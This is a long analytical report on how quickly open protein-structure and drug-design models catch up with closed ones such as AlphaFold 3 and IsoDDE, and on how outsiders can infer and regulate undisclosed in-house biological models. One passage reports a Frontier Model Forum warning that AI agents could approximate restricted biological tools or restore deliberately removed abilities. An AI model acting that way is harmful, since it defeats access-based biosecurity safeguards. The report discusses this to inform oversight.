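The two companies published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. AlphaFold 2 had mainly predicted the shapes of proteins, but the new model could also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, a task called co-folding. The paper described the method in detail but came without code or weights. Outsiders could use the model only through a website that limited daily predictions, barred commercial use and did not accept most drug-like molecules.

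Many scientists objected, because *Nature* normally expects authors to share code so that others can check their work. More than 1,000 people signed an open letter complaining that they could not properly test the model or build on it. Google DeepMind soon promised to release the code for academic use within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024. Academics had to apply for the weights, and drug companies could not use them.

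By then several groups had built their own versions. Chai Discovery released Chai-1 that autumn, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in mid-November, with open weights and a licence that allowed commercial use. Teran writes that Boltz-1 was comparable to AlphaFold 3 in capability but used a quarter of the computing power in training. It came out within days of Google DeepMind's code, so its developers must have worked mainly from the published description. Withholding the code had delayed an open competitor by about six months.

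Boltz-1 and AlphaFold 3 were not comparable on every task. Even Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, scored far below AlphaFold 3 on antibodies in Isomorphic's tests of February 2026. Isomorphic helped build AlphaFold 3 and had no incentive to choose tests that favored Boltz, but the choice of test alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Other open models have since narrowed or closed that gap. In October 2025 the OpenFold consortium released a preview of OpenFold3 under a licence that permits commercial use (Buntz, 2025). The consortium updated the model in March 2026 and reported performance competitive with AlphaFold 3 across a broad set of tasks. On 27 May, Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, which draws on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Biohub told Scientific American that ESMFold2 surpasses AlphaFold 3. These are the developers' own assessments,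 but other scientists can check them because the models are open.

Drug companies are funding some open protein models so that they do not have to depend on Google, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. A company that plans to add its own data loses little by sharing the cost of the base model, so open developers can count on some wealthy backers.

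### The open attempt to match Isomorphic's engine

By the time Biohub released ESMFold2, Isomorphic's closed drug design engine, IsoDDE, had replaced AlphaFold 3 as the model to beat. In February, Gabriele Corso of Boltz told Callaway (2026) that IsoDDE's results were a new baseline to match and then pass. On 3 July, less than five months after Isomorphic announced those results, the biotechnology company Aureka released a preview of an open model called OpenDDE (2026).

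*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, by OpenDDE's developers Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026), reports that the model reaches "IsoDDE-level" accuracy in co-folding. The main evidence is a test on 164 recently published structures of antibodies attached to their targets, chosen to differ from the data used to train earlier models. OpenDDE's top-ranked prediction was at least acceptable in 66.4% of cases, against 51.0% for ESMFold2 and 50.0% for Protenix-v1, an open model from ByteDance. The rates were 25.0% for Boltz-1, 21.9% for the OpenFold3 preview and 16.7% for Chai-1.

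That is a large improvement on other open models, but the comparison with IsoDDE is much less certain. Aureka could not run IsoDDE on the new structures, so it relied on Isomorphic's published scores for other test sets. In their analysis of how performance grows with training, Hua and colleagues describe OpenDDE as "narrowing the gap to IsoDDE", which implies that a gap remains. They make no claim about drug-like molecules, where outside scientists found IsoDDE's results most impressive. In their early tests, a model's skill with pairs of proteins was a poor guide to its skill with small molecules.

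Aureka trained its model on public collections of protein structures and sequences, along with structures that other models had predicted, and excluded experimental structures released after September 2021. It tripled the width of a central part of AlphaFold 3's design, so that part needed about nine times as much computation. Training took roughly 414,000 GPU-hours. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $830,000, not counting staff, data preparation or failed attempts. A well-funded university consortium could afford this.

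Better ranking alone could improve OpenDDE's results, without any new data. The model generates several candidate structures for each case and then picks one. When Hua and colleagues instead picked the best candidate by checking each against the right answer, the success rate rose from 66.4% to 80.1%, which shows that the model often generates a good structure but picks a worse one.

For antibodies, then, a better design and more computing power brought large gains without private data. This supports Corso's doubt that private data were essential to IsoDDE, but it does not show how Isomorphic got its results. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which parts of IsoDDE account for its accuracy.

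### An experiment with five companies' private data

The best test of what private data add comes from the AI Structural Biology Network, a group of nine drug companies organised by the Berlin firm Apheris. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the Protein Data Bank holds more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or investigational drug, and these matter most to the companies. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, citing *Nature*, quotes John Karanicolas of AbbVie, a member company, as saying that the companies hold exactly the data the public archive lacks.

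Five of the nine took part: AbbVie, Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda. They started from the second preview of OpenFold3 and trained it further on 20,167 private structures of proteins with small molecules attached. That roughly tripled the number of drug-related structures available for training.

None of the companies showed its structures to the others. They used federated learning, in which each company trained a copy of OpenFold3 on its own data inside its own computer systems. After every few training steps, each copy sent its updated parameters to a central server, which averaged the five sets and sent the result back for the next round. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes close to a month of continuous training on 80 GPUs, 16 at each company. In every round, the other companies had to wait for the slowest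 one. Before starting, the companies had to agree on common file formats, quality thresholds and a way of splitting the data that kept one company's test cases out of another's training set.

They then tested the models on 1,056 private structures they had held back. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* gives the scores before and after training. *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), adds the scores for Boltz-2, the strongest public model in the comparison.

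| Model | Contact between protein and molecule predicted well | Molecule placed correctly, within 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 Preview 2 | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2 | about 40.9% | about 36.5% |
| OpenFold3 after training on the five companies' data | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The trained model led Boltz-2 by 10 to 11 percentage points, too much to put down to chance in a sample of this size. Training on all five companies' data also worked better than training on any one company's, even a large one's, which matters for estimates of what a single drug company has in-house.

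Newer public data could have explained part of the gain, so the team trained another copy of OpenFold3 using only public structures released up to November 2025. 网易 reports that this copy did clearly worse than the federated model. This is the most important comparison in the experiment because both models had the same starting point and differed mainly in the private data.

The trained model also improved at a task the companies had not targeted. On 443 multi-protein complexes, it predicted the contact between proteins well in 62.6% of cases, compared with about 40% for the public reference model. Private data on small molecules may therefore also help with tasks the data don't cover.

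The advantage may be smaller on structures from other sources, because all the test structures came from the five companies that supplied the training data. Each company picked test projects that the others were unlikely to have worked on, but a company's chemists often use similar molecules and methods from one project to the next, and the model may have learned some of those habits. A fairer test would use structures from a sixth company, or from a public project that none of the five had joined.

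Nobody outside the network can reproduce the result, because the test structures are private and the weights belong to the participating companies. The team did not report scores on public benchmarks or comparisons with the newest models, so it is unclear whether the federated model would beat IsoDDE or OpenDDE. Some indirect support comes from Corso, who said that Boltz had also seen clear improvements when it trained models on drug companies' data. Boltz sells this training as a service, though Corso had earlier played down the role of private data at a competitor.

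The earlier MELLODDY project is another reason for caution. From 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies, including Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, used federated learning to predict the activity of small molecules. The project proved that the method could work, but most people in the industry thought the improvement was modest. NetEase attributes the larger gain in 2026 to better base models, software and training methods. If that is right, private data became more valuable partly because open developers had produced a better model to train on it.

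The results also cast doubt on claims that an open model has caught up. On PoseBusters, a public benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places more than 75% of molecules correctly, and Boltz-2's developers report a similar figure for their model. On the companies' structures, Boltz-2 placed only about 36.5% correctly. Someone who relied on the public benchmark to compare models would conclude that the leading ones were nearly equal and the problem almost solved. Researchers at the University of Basel found a likely reason for the gap in 2025. When they changed physically important parts of a structure, co-folding models' predictions barely changed, which suggests that the models had memorised much of their training data.

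### Blind prediction contests

A blind contest avoids some of these problems, because entrants answer before anyone has published the correct result. In CASP, the best known, organisers collect protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released, and ask teams to predict them from the amino acid sequences. Google DeepMind won with the first AlphaFold in 2018. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median accuracy score of about 92 out of 100, far ahead of the other teams. Scientists accepted the result before they had seen a paper or any code.

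That contest also started one of the clearest races to catch up with a closed model. Researchers at the University of Washington used what Google DeepMind had disclosed about its approach to build an open model, RoseTTAFold, which they released in mid-2021, about seven months after the contest. It was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code at almost the same time, which closed the gap.

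A contest can compare only the models that people enter. Google DeepMind stayed out of CASP in 2022, when many of the leading teams used versions of AlphaFold 2. A company that already has customers has little to gain from entering a strong in-house model, and a loss would be embarrassing.

Blind contests now cover design as well as prediction. Aureka announced in a press release (2026) that it had won AIntibody, an international antibody design competition whose full results appeared in *Nature Biotechnology* in August. The company says its AI-made design surpassed the best result from experimental methods. A win under blind conditions is better evidence of ability than a company's tests of its own model. It is still weak evidence about open and closed models in general, because teams also differ in their expertise and in how much human judgement they add. The win doesn't validate OpenDDE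 either, because designing an antibody is a different task from predicting the structure of a known one.

Isomorphic could resolve some of the doubts about IsoDDE by submitting predictions for unpublished structures. Nobody could then suspect that the answers had been in the engine's training data, and Isomorphic would not have to reveal how the engine works.

### What competitors can copy

A lead that comes from a better method is the easiest kind to lose. AlphaFold 3's competitors had a detailed paper to follow and Aureka had little more than Isomorphic's test scores, but both produced rival models within about half a year. Once researchers know a result is possible, they know which problem is worth their time and money. People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and a design that improves one co-folding model often works in another. Computing power is a modest obstacle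 now, but it could become a bigger one if developers keep making models larger. Aureka, for example, plans to go from 655 million parameters to more than a billion.

Experimental results are much harder to copy, because a rival would have to make the molecules, crystallise the proteins and measure the results itself. The data also does not appear easy to recover from the trained model. NetEase (网易) reports that the five companies' team tried to extract training structures from its own model and found no practical way to do it.

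Public projects are trying to fill the gap. The British government funds OpenBind, which aims to produce and publish more than 500,000 structures of proteins bound to small molecules over five years. At that average rate, it would pass the five companies' 20,167 structures in under three months. Its first release, however, covered only 699 compounds bound to a single viral protein, with binding strengths for 601 of them, according to the University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026). In August it added an open model, OpenBind-0, and 717 new structures, as Colbert (2026) reported in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*. A model also learns less about other proteins from hundreds of structures of one protein than from the same number spread across many drug projects.

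Pfizer, which is paying for exclusive versions of Boltz's and Chai Discovery's models, is also helping to lead LIGAND-AI, an open data project. LIGAND-AI has 18 partners and will study thousands of human proteins, according to EMBL's *Powering drug discovery through AI-ready protein–ligand data*. If OpenBind and LIGAND-AI deliver what they promise, some of today's private advantage will disappear by around 2030.

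By then the companies will have more data too. Four of them, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, have started a second federated project, on how strongly molecules bind. It will use activity measurements from large screening programmes as well as structures. Eli Lilly's TuneLab lets small biotechnology companies use 18 models free in return for data that improve them. A company that keeps retraining its model on tests of its own designs is even harder to catch, because a competitor that matched the model from one round would still lack the results of the next.

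AI agents could shorten the time it takes to reproduce every part of a closed model except its data. The Frontier Model Forum warned in July 2026 that agents may become able to approximate some functions of restricted biological tools using scientific papers, documentation, benchmark datasets and open software. They might also help users restore abilities that a developer deliberately left out. The Forum wants AI companies to test whether their agents can do these things, because that would weaken safeguards that depend on restricting access to a particular tool.

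The Forum warns that this is possible but does not estimate how close an agent could get. It is most plausible where a closed model's advantage comes from a method that others have partly described. If the advantage comes from unpublished experiments, an agent limited to public material would lack the same data as a human team. Agents could still reduce the number of skilled people needed to build a good copy, so a capability might spread to small groups soon after the first open team matched it.

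### Catch-up times so far

Each lead in the table starts at the public announcement of the closed model. In the last two rows, no open model is known to have caught up by early December 2026.

| Closed model | Open model | Time | How close the match was |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, mid-2021 | About 7 months | Close, but less accurate |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Boltz-1, November 2024 | About 6 months | Comparable overall, but probably far behind on antibodies |
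| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | ESMFold2, May 2026 | About 24 months | Better, according to its developer |
| IsoDDE on antibodies, February 2026 | OpenDDE, July 2026 | Just under 5 months | Similar according to its developers, who also report a remaining gap |
| IsoDDE on drug-like molecules, February 2026 | None known | Almost 10 months so far | |
| OpenFold3 trained on five companies' data, September 2026 | None known | Less than 3 months so far | |

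The table contains only three closed models that an open model has matched or nearly matched, all from Google DeepMind or Isomorphic. All three predict structures, and structure prediction has large public archives, standard tests and many academic groups eager to compete. The length of the lead also depends on the task, as the two rows for AlphaFold 3 show, and a surveyor could defend either six months or two years for that model.

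These cases are on record because a company chose to publish results that others could try to match. Competitors can't do that with a model nobody has announced, so its lead could last much longer without anyone outside the company noticing. Researchers also rarely publish failed attempts to match a closed model. For both reasons, the recorded times are probably shorter than typical.

The dates also make the figures understate Isomorphic's lead. Isomorphic must have had a working version of IsoDDE for some time before February, so its true lead over OpenDDE was longer than five months. It has probably improved the engine since February, so OpenDDE may have nearly caught up with the February version while remaining well behind the one Isomorphic's chemists were using in July.

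For structure prediction, these cases suggest that a survey of public models lags the announced state of the art by about six months to two years. A government can tolerate that lag when deciding which types of model to examine more closely. The lag is a greater concern for drug-like molecules, where the one controlled experiment found that private data clearly helped and no public dataset is yet comparable in size.

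None of the cases involves a capability relevant to misuse. Records of how medicines bind to human proteins may not help a model predict how a virus might change. Teran reports that small purpose-built tools have generally done better on that task than large general models such as Evo 2, although nobody had given the large models extra training on viral sequences. A company or government laboratory with a good private collection of virus measurements might therefore take the lead with a modest model. No documented case shows how long open developers would need to match it.

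## What can be inferred about models that nobody outside can examine

Researchers can measure catch-up time only for closed models that somebody has announced. Outsiders don't know how many others exist. Statisticians have a standard method, called capture–recapture, for estimating what a count has missed. Ecologists use it for animals they can't count one by one. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second group. If half of the second group are marked, the first catch probably included about half of the population.

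### Estimating what two surveys both missed

The same reasoning works for surveys of AI models. If one survey finds n₁ models, another finds n₂, and m models are on both lists, then:

Estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one survey finds 400 models, a second finds 300, and 150 are on both lists. The first survey found half of the models on the second list, so it presumably found half of all models, which would put the total at 800. The two lists contain 550 different models, so about 250 would be on neither list.

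Epidemiologists use the method to check disease registers. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* applies a version that adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end, which keeps the estimate steadier when the lists barely overlap. This version gives 798 in the example above. Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019) used the method to check a literature search in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, and estimated that they had retrieved 98.8% of the database records they were trying to match. Epoch AI could compare its results from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex in the same way to estimate roughly how many papers both searches missed.

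*Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the population does not change between the counts, the researcher can recognise an item that appears on both lists, and each survey is equally likely to find any item. None of them holds for biological AI models, because the field grows quickly, some models have many versions or no name, and a famous model is much easier to find than an obscure one. If the surveyors in the example failed to recognise 30 of the 150 shared models, the overlap would fall to 120 and the estimate would rise to 1,000.

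The surveys also have to be independent. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, explains that the estimate is too low if being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other. For example, when the police know about a death at work, the doctor who examines the body is more likely to record it as work-related. Similarly, a model published in *Nature* is easy for a keyword search to find and for an expert to remember. If this raised the overlap in the example from 150 to 200, the estimate would fall from 800 to 600.

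Outsiders can't apply the formula to the Global Risk Index and Epoch AI's survey because the Index team has not named the tools it assessed. The two teams could apply it in confidence, but the estimate would be hard to interpret. It would be pushed down because Epoch AI started from keywords that the Index team supplied, and pushed up because the surveys cover largely different periods.

### Models that neither survey could find

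Suppose drug companies have another 200 models that they have never mentioned in public. The two surveys still find 400 and 300 models, with 150 in both, so the estimate stays at 800. But the true total is now 1,000, and the surveys have missed 450 models instead of 250. The estimate would still be 800 if the companies had 2,000 such models.

The overlap between two lists shows how easy it is to find the kind of model that gets onto lists, but it gives no information about models that can't get onto either. More complicated formulas allow some models to be harder to find than others, but they still assume that every model has some chance of being found, as *On the Identifiability of Latent Class Models for Multiple-Systems Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, 2020) states. An in-house model with no public trace has no such chance, so these formulas can't account for it.

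Even when every item has some chance of appearing on each list, the lists may not be enough to determine the total. Aleshin-Guendel gives an example of two populations. In the first, half of the items have about a 25% chance of appearing on each of two lists, and the other half about a 74% chance. In the second, six in seven items have about a 50% chance, and the seventh is almost certain to appear. Among the items that are listed, both populations produce the same proportions on the first list only, the second list only, and both. But 32% of the first population is on neither list, compared with only 22% of the second. If two surveys had found 550 models in those proportions, the total could be about 800 or about 700, and nobody could tell which from the lists alone.

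Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) argue in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every capture–recapture estimate needs an assumption about how the missing items relate to the ones on the lists, and that the data cannot test it. They conclude that researchers should not publish an estimate if they can't justify an assumption from what they know about the subject. For in-house models, the assumption would be that models which companies keep secret are about as easy to find as models which universities publish. Nobody could defend that, so capture–recapture can at best estimate how many public models the surveys missed.

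A surveyor who cannot list private models could sample companies instead, since companies are much harder to hide. Suppose a surveyor took a list of 500 drug and biotechnology companies, picked 50 at random, and asked each how many in-house biological models it used. If the 50 reported 60 models between them, the estimate for all 500 would be 600. Every in-house model at the listed companies would have a chance of being counted. However, companies could refuse to answer unless the law required it, and those with the most valuable or worrying models might be the most likely to refuse.

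Without such a survey, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, meaning traces of a closed model other than the model itself or its technical paper. These traces can show that a model exists and often what it is for, but they show much less about how good it is.

### Patents, filings and partnerships

Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the company files it. The delay is long, but the published documents are searchable and fairly detailed. *Patent landscape analysis* (van Rijn and Timmis, 2023) recommends studying them systematically, partly because regulators need to know which technologies are coming.

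The main difficulty with in-house models is that drug companies mostly patent drugs rather than models. According to *Exploring SureChEMBL from a drug discovery perspective*, a drug patent covers the compound and its use. If a model produced the compound, the company doesn't have to disclose that in the patent. A patent on the model itself would give a surveyor more information, but it would also show competitors how the model works, and the company could hardly check whether they were using it privately. Many companies will therefore prefer to keep the method a trade secret. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, a study of AI patents, identifies trade secrets as a gap in patent data.

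*Structural characteristics and evolutionary trajectories of knowledge recombination* used patents to study AI drug discovery in China. It started with 92 companies from an industry report and excluded 34 because their main business was something else or they had no relevant patents. The remaining 58 had 494 relevant patents granted between 2011 and 2024, an average of eight or nine each. Patents can therefore reveal a lot of activity, but the researchers needed the industry report to know which companies to look for. They also counted only granted patents, which appear later than applications, so the newest work is probably missing.

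Patents are weak evidence of capability, because applicants write them to claim as much as possible. *Drug development for cryptococcosis treatment* examined patents on treatments for a fungal disease and found evidence of activity against the fungus in only 35% of the relevant ones. There is no reason to expect claims about AI models to be better supported.

Filings with stock exchanges and regulators appear sooner, often within weeks of the end of a quarter. A prospectus, which a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public, may describe its technology at length. False statements in these documents can bring legal penalties, so the documents are more trustworthy than press releases on simple facts, such as whether a company uses its own models. But companies write them for investors, who want to know whether a model will make money.

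Many important developers don't have to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares reported AI incidents with companies' disclosures, covers only SEC-registered companies, so it leaves out OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. In biology, the private start-ups Boltz and Chai Discovery don't have to file either. Isomorphic Labs belongs to Alphabet, which is listed, but Alphabet's investors have little need for details of one subsidiary's models. *Whose Risks Count?* also warns that a company may disclose a type of risk without adequately describing what happened. Similarly, a filing that mentions "proprietary AI models" shows little more than that they exist.

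Partnership announcements come out even faster and usually state the purpose of the work. They also include a price, but this may be a poor measure of a model's capability. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, Eli Lilly agreed in March 2026 to pay the AI drug-discovery company Insilico up to $2.75 billion. Only $115 million of that, about 4%, was an upfront payment. The rest depends on future results, so the upfront payment is the better guide to what Lilly thought the deal was worth at the time. Even that may reflect the drugs Insilico already had more than the model behind them.

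Announced deals can also fail. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that Bristol Myers Squibb dropped a drug from the AI company Exscientia in October 2025, after a deal nominally worth about $1.2 billion. A company that builds a model alone has no deal to announce, so deal announcements are biased towards models that at least two companies know about.

### Job advertisements and computer chips

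Most indirect evidence concerns models that already exist, but a job advertisement can appear before the model does. If a drug company advertises for an engineer to train protein design models on its laboratory data, it probably plans to build such a model or already has one. The advertisement may also mention the number of chips or the kind of data. But companies advertise jobs they never fill and reuse old wording. They also take advertisements down once they have hired someone, so a surveyor would have to save copies. An advertisement describes what a company wants to build, so it is very weak evidence of what the finished model can do.

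Chip purchases can also give early warning. When Lilly announced a cluster of 1,016 NVIDIA chips in October 2025, it planned to use them partly to train large models on its experimental data (Buntz, 2025, *Lilly says it's building pharma's most powerful AI supercomputer with Nvidia*). The cluster started running four months later. In March 2026, the drug company Roche announced that it had more than 3,500 chips across American and European sites (Buntz, 2026, *Six months in, Lilly says its supercomputer is starting to change*). Both the buyer and NVIDIA want publicity for purchases like these, but a company that quietly rents the same computing power may leave no public trace.

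From the number of chips, an outsider can estimate the largest model a company could have trained in a given time. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and keeps them busy at 40% of that speed for 30 days, which is about 2.6 million seconds:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI reports that biological models were trained with between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ FLOP, so this company could match the largest known training runs in a month. The calculation is most useful for ruling out large training runs. A company with ten such chips would need more than eight years for the same run, so it has almost certainly not done one unless it rented more chips.

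The result gives an upper bound on the size of a training run, but not on what the model can do. Training AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, so the company could repeat that training more than 300 times in its month without getting a better model. It could also spend the month training a model that has nothing to do with biology. Epoch AI thinks computing power matters even less for capabilities related to misuse than for biological AI in general.

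Small training runs can produce large gains, as they did when five drug companies trained OpenFold3 on their private structures with only 80 chips. Someone ranking models by computing power would have put their version well below a larger model that was trained on public data and did worse at the task.

### Drugs in clinical trials

The drugs these companies sell should provide some evidence about the models that helped to design them. Jayatunga and colleagues examined the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies founded around AI and identified 75 AI-discovered compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises the results. In Phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 of the 24 compounds with results succeeded. In Phase II, which tests for signs that the drug works, four of the ten with results succeeded.

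The Phase I rate of about 87% is well above the industry's usual rate, while the Phase II rate of 40% is ordinary. But with so few compounds, the true Phase I rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 96%, and the Phase II rate from 17% to 69%.

*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets* (Haque and Sai-Palm), an analysis presented at a cancer conference in 2026, gave a later and larger count of 117 drugs from 63 companies, according to IntuitionLabs. Sixty had completed Phase I, but only eight had completed Phase II. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reported a Phase I success rate of 75% for AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies over the latest three years, substantially higher than for other programmes at similar companies. Phase II success rates were about the same.

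Across the studies, AI-enabled drugs fairly consistently do better in Phase I and no better in Phase II. This suggests that some models help chemists avoid unsafe molecules. But most of the programmes Roland examined used AI to design molecules for known targets, and well-understood targets may simply be safer. Trial results depend on the whole company, including its chemists and its choice of disease, so a good result cannot be credited to a particular model.

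It is also unclear what these studies are counting. The main American trial registry does not record whether AI helped discover a drug, so researchers have to make their own lists. IntuitionLabs notes that another tracker counted more than 173 AI-designed drugs in early 2026, compared with Haque and Sai-Palm's 117. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that companies use "AI-discovered" both for drugs that AI helped with at one stage and for those it shaped throughout. Much of the information comes from the companies.

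The study by Jayatunga and colleagues has a further bias for anyone looking for in-house models. It started with companies founded around AI, so it would miss a drug designed by a model inside Lilly or Pfizer. According to IntuitionLabs, the study counted 67 AI-discovered molecules among 6,147 drugs in development, about 1%. That low share may reflect where the researchers looked more than how much the industry uses AI.

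Drugs also appear long after the models used to design them. Haque and Sai-Palm found that the median company took 6.5 years from its founding to its first Phase I trial, so many of today's candidates reflect models that their owners have since replaced. In the clearest example, Isomorphic Labs had announced what may be the strongest drug design engine in the field but had not named a single drug candidate by the end of July 2026. A survey that ranked companies by their drugs would have placed it below dozens of companies with weaker models.

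### Talks and interviews

Scientists often speak at conferences months before they publish, and a company that wants to recruit has a reason to let them. A talk can describe a model's design, training data and results in more detail than a press release. But the company chooses what to present, and the audience usually can't check it. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, for example, spoke about misuse only because conference organisers had asked it to.

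Of these sources, only interviews let an outsider ask directly about things a company would not bring up, such as whether anyone has tested an in-house model for dangerous abilities. The experts Teran interviewed for the spring review described a pause in efforts to connect chatbots with outside biological tools. They thought it might reflect a more cautious policy at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they could only guess. Employees would know more, but many have signed confidentiality agreements, and those willing to talk may not be typical.

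### Eli Lilly's in-house models

Lilly is a good test of how much can be learned from these sources, because it has said more about its computing than most drug companies. Lilly had about eight specialised chips for research when Thomas Fuchs, its chief AI officer, joined in 2024. It later had 100, and its cluster, LillyPod, has 1,016. Buntz (2026) reports in *Eli Lilly's LillyPod supercomputer goes live with 1,016 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the company is using the cluster for genomics, molecule design, single-cell biology and imaging.

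According to NVIDIA's *Now Live*, Lilly planned to train protein, small-molecule and genome models on the cluster. Lilly will make "select models" available through its TuneLab platform, which implies that it will keep others to itself. In June 2026 Fuchs confirmed that Lilly was training its own large models on chemical, biological, clinical and manufacturing data.

The compute calculation gives a higher limit for Lilly than for the hypothetical company above. NVIDIA rates eight of these chips at 72 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for training with 8-bit numbers, or 9 × 10¹⁵ each. At 40% use for 30 days, the whole cluster could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than nine times the top of Epoch AI's range. The practical limit is probably lower, because scientific models often need more precise numbers, which slow the chips down. Lilly also uses the cluster for other work, including a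 company-wide language model with about 550 billion parameters. But training a single biological model on a tenth of the cluster for a month could still use nearly as much compute as the largest public training runs.

| Inference about Lilly | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It has in-house biological models that it does not share | Fuchs's statement, and the plan to share only selected models | Very high |
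| Some of them learned from its private experimental data | Lilly's stated plans, and the models it already offers through TuneLab | Very high |
| They cover small molecules, proteins and genomes | NVIDIA's list of planned models and the reported uses of the cluster | High for small molecules, fairly high for the others |
| It could train a biological model as large as any public one | The number and speed of its chips | High |
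| It has actually done so | None beyond the fact that it could | Low |
| At least one of its models beats the best public model at some drug design task | Its private data, one reported success, and the five-company experiment | Moderate |
| Its models have, or lack, misuse-relevant capabilities | None | No basis for a judgement |

The moderate grade depends mostly on the five-company experiment, which is relevant because Lilly also has a lot of private data. Lilly's own evidence is weaker. Fuchs has described a model that improved a promising drug candidate's properties by proposing a new chemical fragment for it, but nobody outside can tell whether a public model would have made the same suggestion. Lilly's chemists are also reusing the fragment in work on other targets, which is more persuasive because they would be unlikely to spend time on it if they thought it was useless.

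Lilly also says the cluster lets its scientists evaluate billions of molecular ideas, compared with about 2,000 a year for each target in a productive laboratory. That claim is about speed, and a model could evaluate molecules that quickly even if its predictions were poor.

Some evidence points the other way. Lilly has paid Isomorphic and Insilico for drug discovery work and has hired Chai Discovery to build a model on its data, so its in-house models presumably don't do everything it wants. But a company of Lilly's size can afford to back several approaches, and the Isomorphic deal dates from January 2024, when Lilly still had very few chips. The deals support keeping the grade at moderate but give little reason to lower it.

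Nearly all of this evidence comes from Lilly or from NVIDIA, which sold Lilly the chips. Several articles about the same announcement are not independent evidence, so the grades rest on fewer sources than the number of references suggests. Neither company has much reason to invent the cluster or the models, but both have reasons to make them sound important. The table therefore places much more confidence in claims that they exist than in claims about how well they work.

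The evidence could soon improve. In January 2026 NVIDIA and Lilly announced a joint laboratory, on which they plan to spend $1 billion over five years. Its experiments, data and models are meant to continuously improve one another. If Lilly's scientists publish results from the laboratory on tests that other groups can repeat, outsiders could raise or lower the moderate grade with some confidence.

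Such results might still reveal nothing about misuse. Lilly is also unusually easy to study. If a competitor rented its computing power, worked without partners and kept its staff away from conferences, outsiders might learn nothing about its models until a drug reached trials several years later, and perhaps not even then.

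## Whether firms can be brought to disclose what they have

A drug company that leaves no public trace of its models could still describe them to a government. Few existing rules require this, and companies have good reasons to resist new ones. But the facts biosecurity officials most need are mostly not the ones companies most want to protect.

### What a useful report would contain

A company could describe a model in one page, disclosing its existence, its type, the classes of data used to train it, the results of any tests for misuse-relevant capabilities, and who can use it. For example, a company might report that it has a protein design model trained on public structures and 20,000 of the company's own measurements of human proteins, with no data on pathogens. It might add that 300 employees and one partner company can run the model, and that nobody has tested it for dangerous abilities.

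"Not tested" is a useful answer, because it shows officials where to look. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals would have had to give that answer before its experiment with toxic molecules.

The class of training data may be the most useful item for a company to disclose, since a company always knows what data it used. Carter and Butchello count new experimental data as a risk factor because it may give a model unique abilities, and they are most concerned about new data on pathogens. The bottom of their four-level scale includes models that only predict whether proteins will interact with each other or with small molecules, and the top includes models trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory results. Most drug-company models are probably much nearer the bottom, and a company could often show this with one sentence about its data.

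The report could leave out the weights, the diseases and target proteins the company is working on, and every sequence and molecule in its data. It could give test results as a comparison, such as "no better than the leading open model", without the underlying outputs.

Even a one-page report could give away a trade secret. If a company that had always worked on cancer reported a new model trained on brain proteins, its competitors could guess what it planned to do next. Reporting only broad categories would reduce this problem but not remove it.

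A published list could also guide people to dangerous capabilities. A thief could use it to choose which company to steal from, and an employee with bad intentions could learn from it what the company's model can do. The case for keeping names secret is stronger here than for the Global Risk Index, because strangers can already download many of the tools in the Index.

Both drawbacks grow with the number of people who read the reports, so a confidential report to a small government office is a better option than a public register. But outside researchers could not check whether the office understood what it received, and its files would be worth stealing.

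### Whether existing rules reach an in-house model

The United States came closest to requiring such reports in 2023. President Biden's executive order, published in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to make companies report on powerful models they were training or planned to train. The reports had to cover who held the weights, how the company protected them, and the results of adversarial tests, including any on whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop. The general threshold for reporting was 10²⁶ computing operations, but it was only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

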